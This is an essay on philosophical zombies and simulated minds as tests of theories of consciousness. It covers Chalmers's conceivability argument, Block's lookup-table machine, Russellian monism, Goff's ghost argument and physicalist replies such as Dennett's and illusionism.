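# Philosophical zombies and simulated minds as tests of theories of consciousness

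## What zombies and simulated minds are, and which theories each one tests

A philosophical zombie is an imagined being that is physically identical to a human but has no conscious experience. For example, a woman might smell roasting coffee beans and say "I love that smell." Her zombie twin, identical down to the last molecule, would breathe in the same air, have the same neurons fire, and say the same words in the same tone, but would experience nothing at all. The example comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Zombies*, which adds that few people, if any, think such beings exist. The dispute is over whether they could have existed. If they could, there seems to be more to a mind than its physical properties.

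A simulated mind is an imagined machine that reproduces the workings of a brain, with a chip or a piece of program in place of each neuron. It too says that it loves the smell of coffee. The machine is made of different material from the woman, so a philosopher can deny that it has experience without believing in anything non-physical. It therefore tests which physical facts matter to experience, whereas the zombie tests whether the physical facts settle the facts about experience at all.

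### Three duplicates and three kinds of possibility

A being has experience, or phenomenal consciousness, when there is something it is like for it to be in a state, such as feeling pain or seeing red. Qualia are the felt qualities that make one experience different from another, as the smell of coffee differs from the smell of bread. Physicalists, who hold that the physical facts determine all the facts, can also use the term and take qualia to be physical properties. Property dualists hold that experience is a further feature of the world, which the physical facts alone do not determine.

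A behavioural duplicate gives the same outputs as a human for every possible input, including inputs it never receives. Its internal processes may differ from the human's.

A functional duplicate must also match the human's internal organisation, but it can be made of different material. David Chalmers, the philosopher who did most to make zombies famous, gives the fullest definition in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995). He specifies a functional organisation by listing its components, the possible states of each, and the rules by which each component's next state depends on the inputs and the earlier states of all the components. A further rule determines the outputs. The components can be neurons, silicon chips or anything else that follows these rules. The description must be detailed enough to fix behaviour. Describing the brain as just two hemispheres would be too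 coarse, but describing it at the level of single neurons is probably detailed enough. The two systems must also be in corresponding states at the time, or a sleeping twin would count as the duplicate of a waking one.

A physical duplicate is identical to a human in every physical respect. It is therefore also a functional duplicate, and every functional duplicate is a behavioural one, but the reverse does not hold in either case. In this report, the unqualified word "zombie" means a physical duplicate without experience. The definition is this strict because many physicalists, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, accept that a merely behavioural or functional duplicate might lack qualia, so only the possibility of a physical duplicate without qualia would count against their view.

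"Could exist" also needs a careful definition. A situation is conceivable, in the sense that matters here, if reasoning alone cannot rule it out. This standard is fairly demanding. Someone can understand what pi and rational numbers are without seeing that pi is irrational, but a rational pi is still not conceivable, because a proof rules it out.

A situation is metaphysically possible if reality could have been that way, even with other laws of nature. Saul Kripke imagines God creating the whole physical universe and asks whether he would have to do anything more for there to be experience. Physicalists must answer no, and if they are right, zombies are metaphysically impossible. Many physicalists say zombies are still conceivable, and they compare the case to water. Nobody could have learned by reasoning alone that water is H2O, but given that it is, nothing with a different chemistry could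 have been water.

A situation is nomologically possible if it is compatible with the actual laws of nature. A world where gravity follows an inverse cube law is nomologically impossible, though it involves no contradiction. Physicalists cannot refute dualism by arguing that zombies are nomologically impossible, because a dualist can agree that, under our laws, any physical copy of a human will have experience. The dualist needs a copy without experience to be metaphysically possible, and the usual argument for this starts from the claim that zombies are conceivable.

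Some philosophers write "logical possibility" for what others call conceptual or metaphysical possibility. Sepetyi (2021), in *Robert Kirk's Attempted Intellectual Filicide*, reports that Chalmers has dropped the phrase "logical possibility" and defines the conceivable as whatever cannot be ruled out a priori (by reasoning without observation).

### From Descartes's automata to Kirk's zombies

René Descartes thought that animals were automata and that humans were not. He argued that a machine in human shape could be detected because it could not use language creatively or act appropriately across arbitrarily varied situations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* records that some readers find a forerunner of Alan Turing's test for machines in these remarks. Descartes thought that a human body that suddenly lost its mind might go on breathing and digesting, and might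 even walk or sing, but that nobody would mistake it for a person for long. The question of a perfect copy without a mind therefore did not arise for him, because he thought a mindless copy could not keep behaving like a person.

The eighteenth-century naturalist Charles Bonnet wrote that God could create an automaton that imitated all the actions of a man, including the inner motions that give rise to ideas. If this automaton were given a soul that watched its movements and believed it caused them, Bonnet thought, the result would be a man. Without the soul, the automaton is very nearly a zombie.

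In *On the Hypothesis that Animals Are Automata, and Its History* (1874), the biologist T. H. Huxley quoted Bonnet's passage at length and also cited the case of F., a patient of a Dr Mesnet. F. fell into abnormal states in which he acted in complicated ways while apparently noticing very little. In one such state he wrote a letter on the top sheet of a pile while the experimenter repeatedly pulled the top sheet away. Each time, F. continued on the sheet below. The fifth sheet held only his signature. He then went back to the top of that page, moved his lips as if reading, and made corrections where the words would have been. Huxley thought it impossible to prove whether F. was conscious.

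Huxley accepted that animals and people have experience but concluded that it causes nothing. In animals, he wrote, consciousness accompanies the working of the body as a steam-whistle accompanies the working of a locomotive, without influencing the machinery. He then extended the claim to humans, whom he called "conscious automata". In his view, the feeling we call volition is a sign of the brain state that causes a voluntary act and does not itself cause the act.

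Two ideas lie behind this position. One is causal closure, the principle that every physical effect has a physical cause. Nineteenth-century physics seemed to support it, and the new science of neurophysiology seemed likely to extend it to human behaviour. The other is epiphenomenalism, the view that physical events cause experience but experience has no physical effects. People who accept causal closure and cannot see how experience could be physical tend to become epiphenomenalists. The British philosopher Robert Kirk gives the example of a man who prefers the taste of one wine to another and buys a second bottle of it. It seems obvious that the taste made him buy it. In *Zapping the Zombies*, Kirk explains that epiphenomenalists would say processes in the man's brain caused first the experience and then the purchase, and that he thinks the experience caused the purchase because he knows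 nothing of those processes.

In 1931 the philosopher G. F. Stout argued that if epiphenomenalism is true, it ought to be credible that the course of nature would have been the same had there never been any experience. Human bodies would still have built bridges, used telephones, spoken in Parliament and argued about materialism. Stout was describing what is now called a zombie world, and he meant it as an objection to epiphenomenalism, since common sense finds it incredible.

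Kirk points out that if epiphenomenalism is true, a zombie world is at least conceivable, but a dualist who finds a zombie world conceivable need not be an epiphenomenalist. She may think that experience has physical effects in the actual world, and that causal closure holds only in the zombie world.

Keith Campbell's *Body and Mind* (1970) brought the idea into the modern debate. Campbell held that brain physiology is very likely complete "in principle", meaning that it can explain events in the brain without appeal to anything outside physiology. Bricke (1975), in *Interaction and Physiology*, quotes this claim and attacks the argument against dualist interaction that Campbell based on it. Campbell also used an "imitation man", whose brain states matched ours exactly but who felt no pain and saw no colours, to argue against the theory that mental states are nothing but brain states. Williams,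 reviewing *Body and Mind*, called the imitation man self-contradictory, arguing that words for mental states have meaning only because observable behaviour supplies criteria for their use, so a being that met all the criteria could not lack the states. This objection begs the question by assuming that nobody can talk meaningfully about a quality of experience that behaviour does not reveal.

Kirk named zombies in two 1974 papers, *Sentience and Behaviour* and *Zombies v. Materialists*. He argued that physicalists must accept the Entailment Thesis, which holds that the purely physical truths about the world entail the mental truths by logical or conceptual necessity. If zombies are possible, that thesis is false. According to a review of his later book *Zombies and Consciousness* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Kirk recalls that the idea turned him from a "hard-nosed physicalist" into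 a "zombie freak" because it seemed to demolish functionalism as well as behaviourism. He has since changed sides and now holds that the idea is incoherent. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he writes that his 1974 arguments fall well short and rely on much the same intuitions as the zombie idea itself.

### Block's lookup table

A much cruder duplicate is enough to challenge behaviourism, the view that having a mental state is just being disposed to behave in certain ways. The American philosopher Ned Block designed one in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He started from Turing's test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell which is which. He first drew from it the best account of intelligence he could give the behaviourist, that intelligence is the capacity to produce sensible verbal responses to any sequence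 of verbal stimuli. He chose the word "capacity" so that paralysed people, and clever people who play dumb, would still count as intelligent.

Block then described the machine. A typist can produce only finitely many strings of letters in an hour, so the set of all possible hour-long typed conversations is finite, though enormous. A large team of programmers goes through the set and keeps every conversation in which one party's remarks all make sense. To keep the personality consistent, they might allow only the replies that Block's Aunt Bertha would give. The machine stores the result. When the judge types sentence A, the machine looks up the conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. When the judge answers with C, the machine looks up the conversations that begin A, B, C and prints the fourth sentence of one of them. It continues this way until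 the hour is over. For a longer test, the programmers prepare longer conversations. Sense organs with finite resolution can receive only finitely many sequences of stimuli in a given time, so Block thinks the same method could in principle run a robot that acts as sensibly as a person in any situation.

The machine passes the Turing test, but Block says it has the intelligence of a toaster because any intelligence in its answers comes from its programmers.

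Block's machine would be absurdly large. He estimates that if there are 10<sup>15</sup> meaningful sentences of twenty words and an hour's conversation uses a hundred of them, there are (10<sup>15</sup>)<sup>100</sup>, or 10<sup>1500</sup>, possible conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that this does not help behaviourists, because they offered an analysis of what intelligence is, and a single coherent counterexample defeats such an analysis whether or not anyone could build it. Daniel Dennett proposed an amendment that would exclude the machine: a system is intelligent if it responds sensibly without an exponential explosion of search. But this adds a condition on what happens inside the system, which is what Block wanted the behaviourist to concede. Hanoch Ben-Yami argues in *Behaviorism and psychologism* that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not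 its inner process, shows that it lacks intelligence. Block had already considered one such behavioural failing, which is that the machine cannot discuss this week's news because its stored answers are out of date, but a castaway could not discuss the news either and may still be highly intelligent.

All this concerns intelligence rather than experience. Behaviourism about experience already faced problems. Hilary Putnam had imagined people who feel pain and never show it, and one can equally imagine perfect pretenders who show it and never feel it. But a pretender still has a mind and a strong wish to seem in pain, while the lookup machine has neither. If smelling coffee were just behaving as though one smelled it, a robot that looked up its every move in a table could smell coffee. A behaviourist can accept that conclusion, and I know of no proof that she is wrong, but it is very hard to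 believe.

Functionalists can consistently deny that the lookup machine has a mind, because it duplicates human behaviour without duplicating human organisation. They hold that a mental state is the state it is because of its causal role: what brings it about, how it affects other states, and what behaviour it leads to. Between question and answer, the machine only searches a list, so no state in it plays the role of remembering the last cup of coffee or comparing one smell with another.

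Block was a critic of functionalism, and he thought his lookup machine removed one of its defences. Critics had imagined a body run by a network of tiny people who together copy the functional organisation of a brain, and had asked whether it could have a mind. Some functionalists said it could, arguing that inner differences are irrelevant when they make no difference to behaviour. The lookup machine defeats that argument, but functionalists can still give the better answer that, unlike the lookup table, the network has the right functional organisation. In a footnote, Block comes close to granting this for intelligence. He allows that some systems of this kind would be intelligent, but denies that others would be, because the causal relations among their states do not mirror those among ours. His doubts about experience were separate, and the lookup machine does not bear on them.

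### Verdicts theory by theory

Identity theorists say that an experience is identical to a brain state, just as water is identical to H2O. Their stock example equates pain with the firing of nerve fibres called C-fibres. Defenders of biological views hold that experience depends on features of living tissue that a copy in another material may lack. Integrated information theory (IIT), developed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, identifies experience with the integrated cause-effect structure of a physical system, which is roughly the way its parts jointly constrain one another's past and future states. In IIT, Φ measures the quantity of experience.

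In the table, "requires, metaphysically" means a duplicate without experience is impossible under any laws of nature. "Requires, nomologically" means only that it is impossible under the actual laws.

| Theory | Behavioural duplicate | Functional duplicate in silicon | Physical duplicate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviourism | Requires experience, metaphysically | Requires it, metaphysically | Requires it, metaphysically |
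| Functionalism | Leaves it open, nomologically and metaphysically; inner organisation decides | Requires it, metaphysically | Requires it, metaphysically |
| Biological views | Leave it open, nomologically and metaphysically; the tissue decides | Strong versions deny it, nomologically; weaker ones leave it open | Require it, nomologically; metaphysically too if the holder is a physicalist |
| IIT | Leaves it open, nomologically and metaphysically; causal structure decides | Denies the brain's experience to a program on a conventional computer, metaphysically; leaves it open for chips wired as neurons are | Requires it, metaphysically |
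| Identity-theory physicalism | Leaves it open, nomologically and metaphysically; the brain state decides | Denies it human kinds of experience, metaphysically; leaves other kinds open | Requires it, metaphysically |
| Property dualism | Leaves it open, nomologically and metaphysically | Leaves it open, metaphysically; nomologically, the answer depends on which laws link matter to experience | Requires it, nomologically, on the usual version; leaves it open, metaphysically |

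Some of these entries are simplified. Functionalists disagree about whether zombies are even conceivable. Those who take the causal role to be part of the meaning of words like "pain" say zombies are inconceivable, while those who regard functionalism as a discovery can allow that zombies are conceivable but impossible. Philosophers also disagree about whether physicalism excludes zombies. Stephan Leuenberger has suggested that a physicalist could admit a world physically identical to ours in which something non-physical blocks experience from arising. This is hard to reconcile with the identity theory, because if pain is a brain state, nothing could block the pain while leaving the brain state in place.

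The silicon column separates physicalist theories that the zombie test cannot. A functionalist and an identity theorist agree that zombies are impossible but disagree about whether a silicon copy of the woman could enjoy the smell of coffee as she does.

Chalmers shows that the division can also run the other way. He asks two questions about the link between brains and experience. The first is whether the physical process necessitates experience or is connected to it by a contingent law, like the law of gravity. The second is which physical properties give rise to experience. He sides with the dualists on the first question. *Chalmers' Zombie Argument* (Kind 2011) reprints his statement that zombies probably cannot exist under our laws of nature but could have existed in a very different sort of universe. He sides with the functionalists on the second. Using a thought experiment in which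 chips replace neurons one at a time, he argues that under the actual laws a functional duplicate has the same experiences as the original, whether it is made of neurons, chips or water-pipes. He claims that the argument makes this conclusion plausible, not that it proves it.

The two answers are consistent. Chalmers grants that a silicon copy without experience is intelligible. He compares it with a world in which relativity is false, which is also intelligible but gives us no reason to doubt relativity. His position, which he calls "nonreductive functionalism", implies that if someone built a silicon copy of the coffee drinker, it would experience the smell of the coffee. An identity theorist who rejects the zombie as impossible may well deny this.

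## The dualist argument from conceivable zombies

Identity theorists said that pain is the firing of C-fibres. In *Naming and Necessity*, Saul Kripke (1980) replied that God could not have made pain just by creating C-fibres and making them fire; God would also have had to make the firing feel like pain.

Heat only seems to work the same way. Heat is the motion of molecules, so God could not have set the molecules moving and left out the heat. Kripke argued that this seems possible because God could have made the moving molecules and no creatures to feel them as hot, and we mistake that world, which still contains heat, for one without it. The same explanation doesn't work for pain. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare reproduce Kripke's reason, which is that if C-fibres fire and nobody feels pain, there is no pain.

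Chalmers widened the question from C-fibres to the whole physical universe. In its simplest form, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives, the argument has three steps:

1. Zombies are conceivable.
2. Whatever is conceivable is possible.
3. So zombies are possible.

If the third step is true, God could have created everything physical in our world and left it a world of zombies. Our world contains experience, so he must have added something more, and the physical facts are not all the facts.

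The argument only works if "conceivable" means more than "imaginable." If a claim were conceivable whenever someone understood the words and noticed nothing wrong, it would be conceivable that pi is rational, and step 2 would imply that pi could be rational. Since pi can't be rational, step 2 is false under this low standard, even though the standard makes step 1 easy to accept.

Picturing a scene is also not enough. Someone might think she can conceive of Fermat's last theorem being false because she can picture famous mathematicians announcing a counterexample. But she has pictured a world where the theorem is true and some mathematicians have made a mistake. Chalmers therefore asks for ideal conceivability. A hypothesis is ideally conceivable if no reasoning, however long or good, could rule it out. The negation of a hard theorem may seem conceivable to everyone alive and still fail this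 test.

### Why Chalmers thinks that zombies are conceivable

In *The Conscious Mind* (1996), Chalmers admits that his first reason for thinking zombies are conceivable is close to a brute intuition. He compares the zombie to a mile-high unicycle. Nobody can prove that the idea of such a unicycle makes sense, but he thinks it is plainly coherent, and that anyone who disagrees ought to point to the contradiction. He finds no contradiction in the zombie either. A weakness of the comparison is that we know exactly what a unicycle is, while the nature of experience is what is in dispute.

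Chalmers next considers a silicon copy of a brain. Most people can conceive of such a copy having no experience, whether or not they believe it. Replacing the chips with neurons, while keeping the same organisation, turns this into a description of a zombie, and Chalmers sees no reason why the change of material would make a coherent description contradictory. If silicon does not logically entail experience, he thinks, neither does biochemistry. In his view, we suppose otherwise only because we have always encountered biochemistry and experience together.

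A critic may object that nobody can imagine a hundred billion neurons in detail, so nobody knows what a full description of them would rule out. Chalmers answers that complexity alone could not entail experience. The detail would have to matter by making something else possible, such as fine perception or wide access to information, and we can imagine a zombie with as much of that as we like. An opponent who thinks the detail matters in some other way needs to explain how.

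Other arguments concern what a person could learn from the physical facts. Frank Jackson's Mary is a neuroscientist who knows every physical fact about colour vision but has lived her whole life in a black-and-white room. It seems that she does not know what it is like to see red and could not work it out from her physical knowledge. Chalmers adds that if we had only the physical facts about human beings, we would find organisms that claim to have mysterious inner experiences, and we might naturally conclude that they had none. We know otherwise because each of us has experiences. He also points out that philosophers have a problem of other minds but no problem of other lives or other heights, because enough physical information settles whether a thing is alive and how tall it is.

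His most important reason is that we have no suitable analysis of experience. To deduce from physics that something is alive, one needs at least a rough account of what being alive amounts to. Biologists can give one in terms of what living things do, and one can then deduce from the physical facts that the thing does all this. Deducing experience would require the same kind of account, and the only candidates Chalmers thinks even remotely tenable are functional. For example, a state might count as conscious if the person can report it, or if it makes information available for controlling behaviour. He replies that these proposals change the subject, because someone could explain in full how a person reports a pain and pulls her hand away without explaining why it hurts. He compares them to defining "world peace" as "a ham sandwich", which would make world peace easier to achieve only by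 changing what the term means.

He also objects, more specifically, that functional concepts have vague boundaries, so when someone asks whether bacteria learn or a computer virus is alive, the best answer is usually "in a sense". Whether there is anything it is like to be a mouse seems a different kind of question. The mouse's experience may be very faint, but either it has some or it has none, and we cannot settle which by deciding how to use a word. This argument is weaker than the previous one, since a functionalist can reply that experience has vague boundaries too and that we merely find this hard to picture.

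Chalmers thinks that a structural analysis of experience, as some biochemical arrangement, is even less promising than a functional one as an account of what the word means, whatever experience turns out to be. Chalmers (2002), in *Consciousness and its Place in Nature*, generalizes the point. Physical accounts explain at most structure and function, meaning how things are arranged in space and time and what causal roles they play. Explaining these is not enough to explain experience, so no physical account explains experience. Better physics will not help, because it will describe more structure and more function. This argument goes well beyond the unicycle example because it gives a reason to expect that no hidden contradiction will ever turn up in the idea of a zombie. Deriving a contradiction would require a link between physical concepts and the concept of experience, and the only available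 link is a functional definition that leaves the experience out.

Daniel Stoljar and Melissa Ebbers noticed that Chalmers counts truths about space and time as structural, but elsewhere defines spatial and temporal terms by the experiences that space and time cause in us. On those definitions, some structural truths already imply truths about experience, so his premise is trivially false. Roelofs, in *The Compatibility of the Structure-and-Dynamics Argument and Phenomenal Functionalism about Space*, argues that a small and well-motivated change to the premise avoids this. The problem seems to lie in the premise's wording, because nobody would think that defining "space" in terms of experience explains experience. The serious opposition comes from philosophers who accept a functional definition of experience and so deny that zombies are conceivable at all.

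### Two ways of being conceivable and two ways of being possible

It seems that even an ideally conceivable situation can be impossible. For example, it is conceivable but not possible that water is not H2O, and some physicalists say the same of zombies. Chalmers, in *The Two-Dimensional Argument Against Materialism*, replies to them with two-dimensional semantics, a theory that gives two ways to evaluate a sentence at a possible world.

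In an imagined world called Twin Earth, the clear liquid in the lakes and oceans is some other compound, XYZ. If chemists discovered that their instruments were faulty and that our own lakes had held XYZ all along, we should conclude that water is not H2O. Chalmers calls supposing this about our own world "considering Twin Earth as actual", and says that Twin Earth *verifies* the sentence "water is not H2O".

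Given that our lakes contain H2O, we can ask what they would have contained if the world had been like Twin Earth. Kripke answers that they would have contained a watery liquid that was not water. Here we consider Twin Earth as counterfactual, and it does not *satisfy* "water is not H2O", because "water" still refers to H2O, as it does in our world.

From these two ways of using a world Chalmers gets two kinds of conceivability and two kinds of possibility.

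| A sentence is ... | if ... | "Water is not H2O" |
|---|---|---|
| primarily conceivable | ideal reasoning alone cannot rule out that it is actually true | Yes |
| primarily possible | some possible world verifies it | Yes, because Twin Earth does |
| secondarily conceivable | one can coherently conceive of its having been true, given what the words in fact refer to | No |
| secondarily possible | some possible world satisfies it | No |

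The water example shows that primary conceivability does not guarantee secondary possibility, which is what philosophers ordinarily mean by metaphysical possibility. But when we conceive that water is not H2O, we are still conceiving of a possible world, and our only error is in how we describe it. Kripke's other examples follow the same pattern. "Heat is not the motion of molecules" is true of no world considered as counterfactual, but a world in which something else causes our sensations of heat verifies it. Chalmers concludes that none of these cases counts against the principle he needs, that whatever is ideally and primarily conceivable is primarily possible.

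The link between secondary conceivability and secondary possibility also looks secure, but it would not help his argument. To know whether zombies are secondarily conceivable, one would first have to know whether experience is in fact a physical state, as water is H2O, and the argument is supposed to settle that.

### The argument premise by premise

Let P be the conjunction of all the microphysical truths about the universe, and let Q be a truth about experience, for example that someone is conscious. "P and not-Q" then describes a world that is physically just like ours but contains no experience. The full argument runs:

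1. "P and not-Q" is conceivable (ideally and primarily).
2. If it is conceivable, it is primarily possible.
3. If it is primarily possible, then it is secondarily possible or Russellian monism is true.
4. If it is secondarily possible, physicalism is false.
5. So physicalism is false or Russellian monism is true.

The case for the first premise is the one already given, but the premise doesn't require zombies to be conceivable. Q can be any truth about experience, such as the exact shade that someone sees at the edge of her visual field. We need only conceive of a physical duplicate of her who for one moment sees a slightly different shade there. Chalmers uses this to set aside objections that depend on the strangeness of zombies. Many people can make sense of a being that sees blues as slightly greener than they do, even if they cannot make sense of one that talks sincerely about feelings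 it lacks.

The argument depends mostly on its second premise. To refute it, a critic needs a sentence that ideal reasoning cannot rule out but that is true in no possible world. Chalmers says that there are no clear examples, and the familiar candidates do all fail. This supports the premise but doesn't prove it, because it could hold for water, heat and the planet Venus and still fail for experience, as many physicalists think it does.

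The third premise is necessary because physicalism requires that P could not have been true without Q, which is a claim about secondary possibility. So far the argument has shown only that there is a possible world that verifies "P and not-Q". Like Twin Earth, that world might resemble ours so closely that we misdescribe it. The misdescription could lie in two places.

It could lie in Q, if the beings in the imagined world lack only something that resembles experience and do have experience itself. Chalmers follows Kripke in thinking that this makes no sense, because whatever feels like consciousness is consciousness, whereas a liquid can look like water without being water.

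It could also lie in P, where Chalmers does find a gap. Physicists tell us what mass does. It resists acceleration and takes part in gravitational attraction. Suppose that in another world a different property, which he calls "schmass", does all of this, and that "schmarge" plays the role of charge. If our world turned out to be like that, we would say that schmass was what we had been calling mass, so such a world verifies P. But it does not satisfy P, because it contains no mass. It has the same structure as our world, but different properties play the roles in that structure.

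The zombie world may be a world of this kind. If so, the structure of our physics does not guarantee experience, but that structure together with the properties that fill its roles does, as Russellian monists believe. If mass is by definition whatever plays the mass role, then verifying P and satisfying P are the same, and the argument leads directly to dualism. Chalmers finds this view of mass less plausible, so his conclusion leaves Russellian monism as an alternative to dualism.

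The fourth premise restates Kripke's image with one repair. A physicalist about our world can accept that another possible world has all our physics plus some non-physical experiences. If Q were a negative truth, such as that nobody has ever felt a certain kind of ecstasy, "P and not-Q" could be true in that other world without refuting physicalism about ours. Chalmers therefore requires Q to be a positive truth, one that no addition to the world could make false. Alternatively, he adds the clause "and that is all" to P, so that the imagined world contains only what its physics requires.

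### Russellian monism

Russellian monism is named after Bertrand Russell, who held that science reveals how physical things are related to each other but leaves their inner nature unknown. For example, to say that an electron has negative charge is to say that it repels other electrons, attracts protons and so on. Physics lists such dispositions, and many philosophers think that something about the electron must account for them. Russellian monists propose that experience comes from this underlying nature. The properties that make it up may be very simple experiences, or they may be "protophenomenal", meaning that they are not experiences themselves but add up to experiences when matter is organised in the right way.

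This proposal explains why zombies are conceivable. When we imagine a zombie, we hold fixed everything that physics describes. Physics does not describe the underlying nature, so we can leave it out, and experience along with it. A duplicate that also shared the underlying nature would be conscious.

Whether this view counts as physicalism depends partly on how the word is used. On this view, brains are made only of matter, but there is much more to matter than physics describes. Chalmers calls it a "highly distinctive" form of physicalism, with much in common with property dualism, and expects many physicalists to reject it. The view is clearly attractive in one way to people who dislike dualism, because it places experience among the properties responsible for physical causation, so experience need not be without effects. However, nobody can say what a protophenomenal property is like,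 and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the view has to accept as a brute fact that the special properties in our world yield experience, while others that would play the same role do not.

### Goff's argument from ghosts

Philip Goff thinks physicalists of this kind have faced too little criticism, but in *Ghosts and Sparse Properties* (2010) he agrees that zombies do not threaten their view, which he calls "funny physicalism". These physicalists accept that a zombie could duplicate everything physics describes. Their view would be refuted if a zombie could also duplicate the hidden nature of matter, but we don't understand that nature, so we have no reason to think such a zombie is possible.

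Goff therefore reverses the thought experiment. He replaces the zombie, which has a body but no experience, with a ghost, whose only fundamental property is what it is like to be that ghost. Your ghost twin has experiences exactly like yours. Goff reports that philosophers in conference bars tend to say at first that they cannot conceive of this, and he suspects that they are trying to picture something floating in space. He recommends Descartes's exercise of supposing that an evil demon has deceived you about the whole physical world, including your own brain. You still cannot doubt that you exist and that there is something it is like to be you. If you then suppose that you have no other properties, you are conceiving of your ghost twin.

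From here Goff argues that Russellian monists must accept that ghosts are possible. They have already rejected definitions of experience as a functional state, so they cannot call ghosts incoherent for lacking the underlying mechanism such a state would need. They also cannot easily call ghosts conceivable but impossible, because their own case against ordinary physicalism assumes that when we think of an experience in terms of what it is like, whatever we can conceive is possible.

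The possibility of ghosts does not refute anyone on its own, because your ghost twin is a different individual from you, and its possibility does not show that you could exist without a body. Goff completes the argument with David Lewis's idea of sparse properties, the few properties that make things genuinely resemble each other. Together they describe a world completely and without redundancy, which makes them the fundamental ones. Two of your ghost twins, Bill and Ben, would resemble each other because they share a property, their experience, which is fundamental in their world. But you resemble Bill in exactly the way that Ben does, so you share that property too, and if it is sparse, it is fundamental in your case as well. Russellian monists have to deny this, since they hold that your experience is built up from the natures of the particles in your brain.

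Goff sees further advantages in ghosts. Some people will not judge whether zombies are conceivable until neuroscience is complete, but conceiving of a ghost requires no neuroscience. Anyone who says she cannot conceive of one can try the exercise in doubt. In *A priori physicalism, lonely ghosts and cartesian doubt*, Goff (2012) again argues that ghosts are more effective than zombies in several respects.

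The exercise may show less than Goff needs. If I doubt that I have a brain, I think of myself as a subject of experience and leave open what else I am. To conceive of a ghost, I must think of something that has no nature beyond being a subject of experience, and it is not obvious that doubt is enough for this. O'Conaill (2021) grants that ghosts are conceivable but argues that we conceive of them by stipulating things about the imagined scene, and that this ability undermines our confidence that what we conceive is possible. If O'Conaill is right, Goff still has an argument against physicalists who think that ghosts are inconceivable, but not against those who think that they are conceivable but impossible. Goff claims to have set Russellian monists a serious challenge, not to have refuted them. They can avoid the challenge by giving up Lewis's account of fundamental properties, which is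 a much smaller sacrifice than giving up the physical basis of experience.

### The laws that a dualist adds

A philosopher who accepts the zombie argument and rejects Russellian monism is left with property dualism. Chalmers's version, which he calls "naturalistic dualism", adds to physics some fundamental laws about which experiences accompany which physical processes. It does not include a soul that moves the body. He compares this addition with James Clerk Maxwell's introduction of new fundamental laws for electromagnetism in the nineteenth century, after physicists had failed to explain it in mechanical terms. Chalmers suspects that many self-described materialists already hold such a view without realizing it, because they say that the mind "arises from" the brain, a phrase nobody uses for learning, which is just something the brain does.

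Because of these laws, Chalmers can deny that zombies exist and expect a molecule-for-molecule copy of himself to be conscious. The laws do not hold in the zombie world.

The argument does not count against conscious machines, since the laws linking physical systems to consciousness might depend on a system's organisation, whatever its material. Chalmers suspects that even a robot body run by the population of China, with one person doing the job of each neuron, would have experience. His argument requires only that one can deny this without contradiction, and he thinks the same is true of a human being. The physical description of a brain, whether silicon or living, does not entail that it is conscious, but a law of nature may make it so.

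## Physicalist answers to the zombie argument

A physicalist has to say which premise of the zombie argument is false. Chalmers (2006), in *Phenomenal Concepts and the Explanatory Gap*, sorts physicalists by which premise they reject. Type-A physicalists say that zombies are not conceivable, at least for someone who has thought about them properly. Type-B physicalists say that zombies are conceivable but impossible. Other critics say that the argument must be flawed, whichever premise is to blame, because the same reasoning would also prove physicalism.

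### Dennett's charge that people under-imagine zombies

Dennett argues that people who say they can conceive of a zombie have not tried hard enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his complaint that they "invariably underestimate the task of conception" and end up imagining something that violates their own definition.

The coffee drinker's zombie twin has to do everything that she does. It tells fresh coffee from stale, remembers a kitchen where it smelled the same blend, notices that today's cup is weaker, and wonders aloud why it likes the smell so much. The processes that produce all this in her must also go on in the twin. Someone who pictures an automaton reciting the right words is picturing something simpler than the twin. Dennett holds that consciousness is a huge complex of informational capacities, not a "single wonderful separable thing". If he is right, a twin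 with all of these capacities is conscious too.

Chalmers can accept the whole list, since his zombies have all of these capacities. Dennett's charge does weaken any intuition that came from picturing an automaton. But to conclude that zombies are inconceivable, Dennett also needs the premise that experience is nothing more than these capacities, which dualists deny. A proof of functionalism would settle the matter, but a critic of the zombie argument can't simply assume it.

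Some philosophers look for a contradiction that doesn't depend on functionalism. Kirk thinks there is one in the idea that people could be in touch with experiences that have no effects. Alexander Carruth starts from the view that every property is both a disposition and a quality, and that the two are the same thing. A zombie world has all of our world's physical dispositions, so on this view it also has the qualities that go with them, and experience cannot be missing. Henry Taylor replies that Carruth wrongly distinguishes physical from phenomenal properties, because physical properties are not just dispositions. Carruth's starting point is also at least as controversial as the claim that zombies are conceivable, so it is unlikely to persuade a dualist.

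### The conditional analysis of qualia

John Hawthorne, Robert Stalnaker and David Braddon-Mitchell independently proposed that what the word "qualia" refers to depends on what our world actually contains. If it contains non-physical properties that fit our idea of qualia, those are the qualia, and a physical duplicate of a human could lack them. If it contains no such properties, qualia are whichever physical properties play the right role, and no physical duplicate could lack them.

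This proposal explains why zombies seem conceivable. We can't tell by reasoning alone which kind of world we live in, so we can't rule out the possibility of zombies that way either. Braddon-Mitchell thinks people mistake this for being able to conceive of a zombie.

He supports the analysis by imagining that an infallible oracle announces that our world is purely physical. We would conclude that experience is physical, not that nobody has ever been in pain. So part of what we mean by "experience" seems to be that, if our world is purely physical, the word refers to something physical.

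Chalmers agrees that people would respond to the oracle in this way but, following Torin Alter, explains it differently. We are more certain that we are conscious than we are of any philosophical theory, so we would go on believing that we are conscious whatever the oracle said about the nature of consciousness. We know that we are conscious by having experiences, not by reflecting on the meaning of a word, so our response doesn't reveal what the word means. Raamy Majeed has defended the analysis against both Chalmers and Alter. Still, Alter's explanation fits the oracle story at least as well as Braddon-Mitchell's, and apart from the story we have little reason to think that our concept of experience has this conditional form.

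### Illusionism

An illusionist would respond to the oracle differently. She would say that experience, as dualists describe it, has turned out not to exist.

Keith Frankish, a leading defender of illusionism, observes in *Zombies, duplicates, and theories of consciousness* (2022) that the kind of consciousness zombies lack is hard to describe, and that people take it to be obvious from introspection. Illusionists think introspection misleads us about this. On this view, when the coffee drinker attends to the smell, her brain represents her state as having a private, indescribable quality, but nothing has that quality. She still smells, enjoys and remembers the coffee, because a brain can do all these things. Her physical duplicate does them too, so it lacks nothing that she has.

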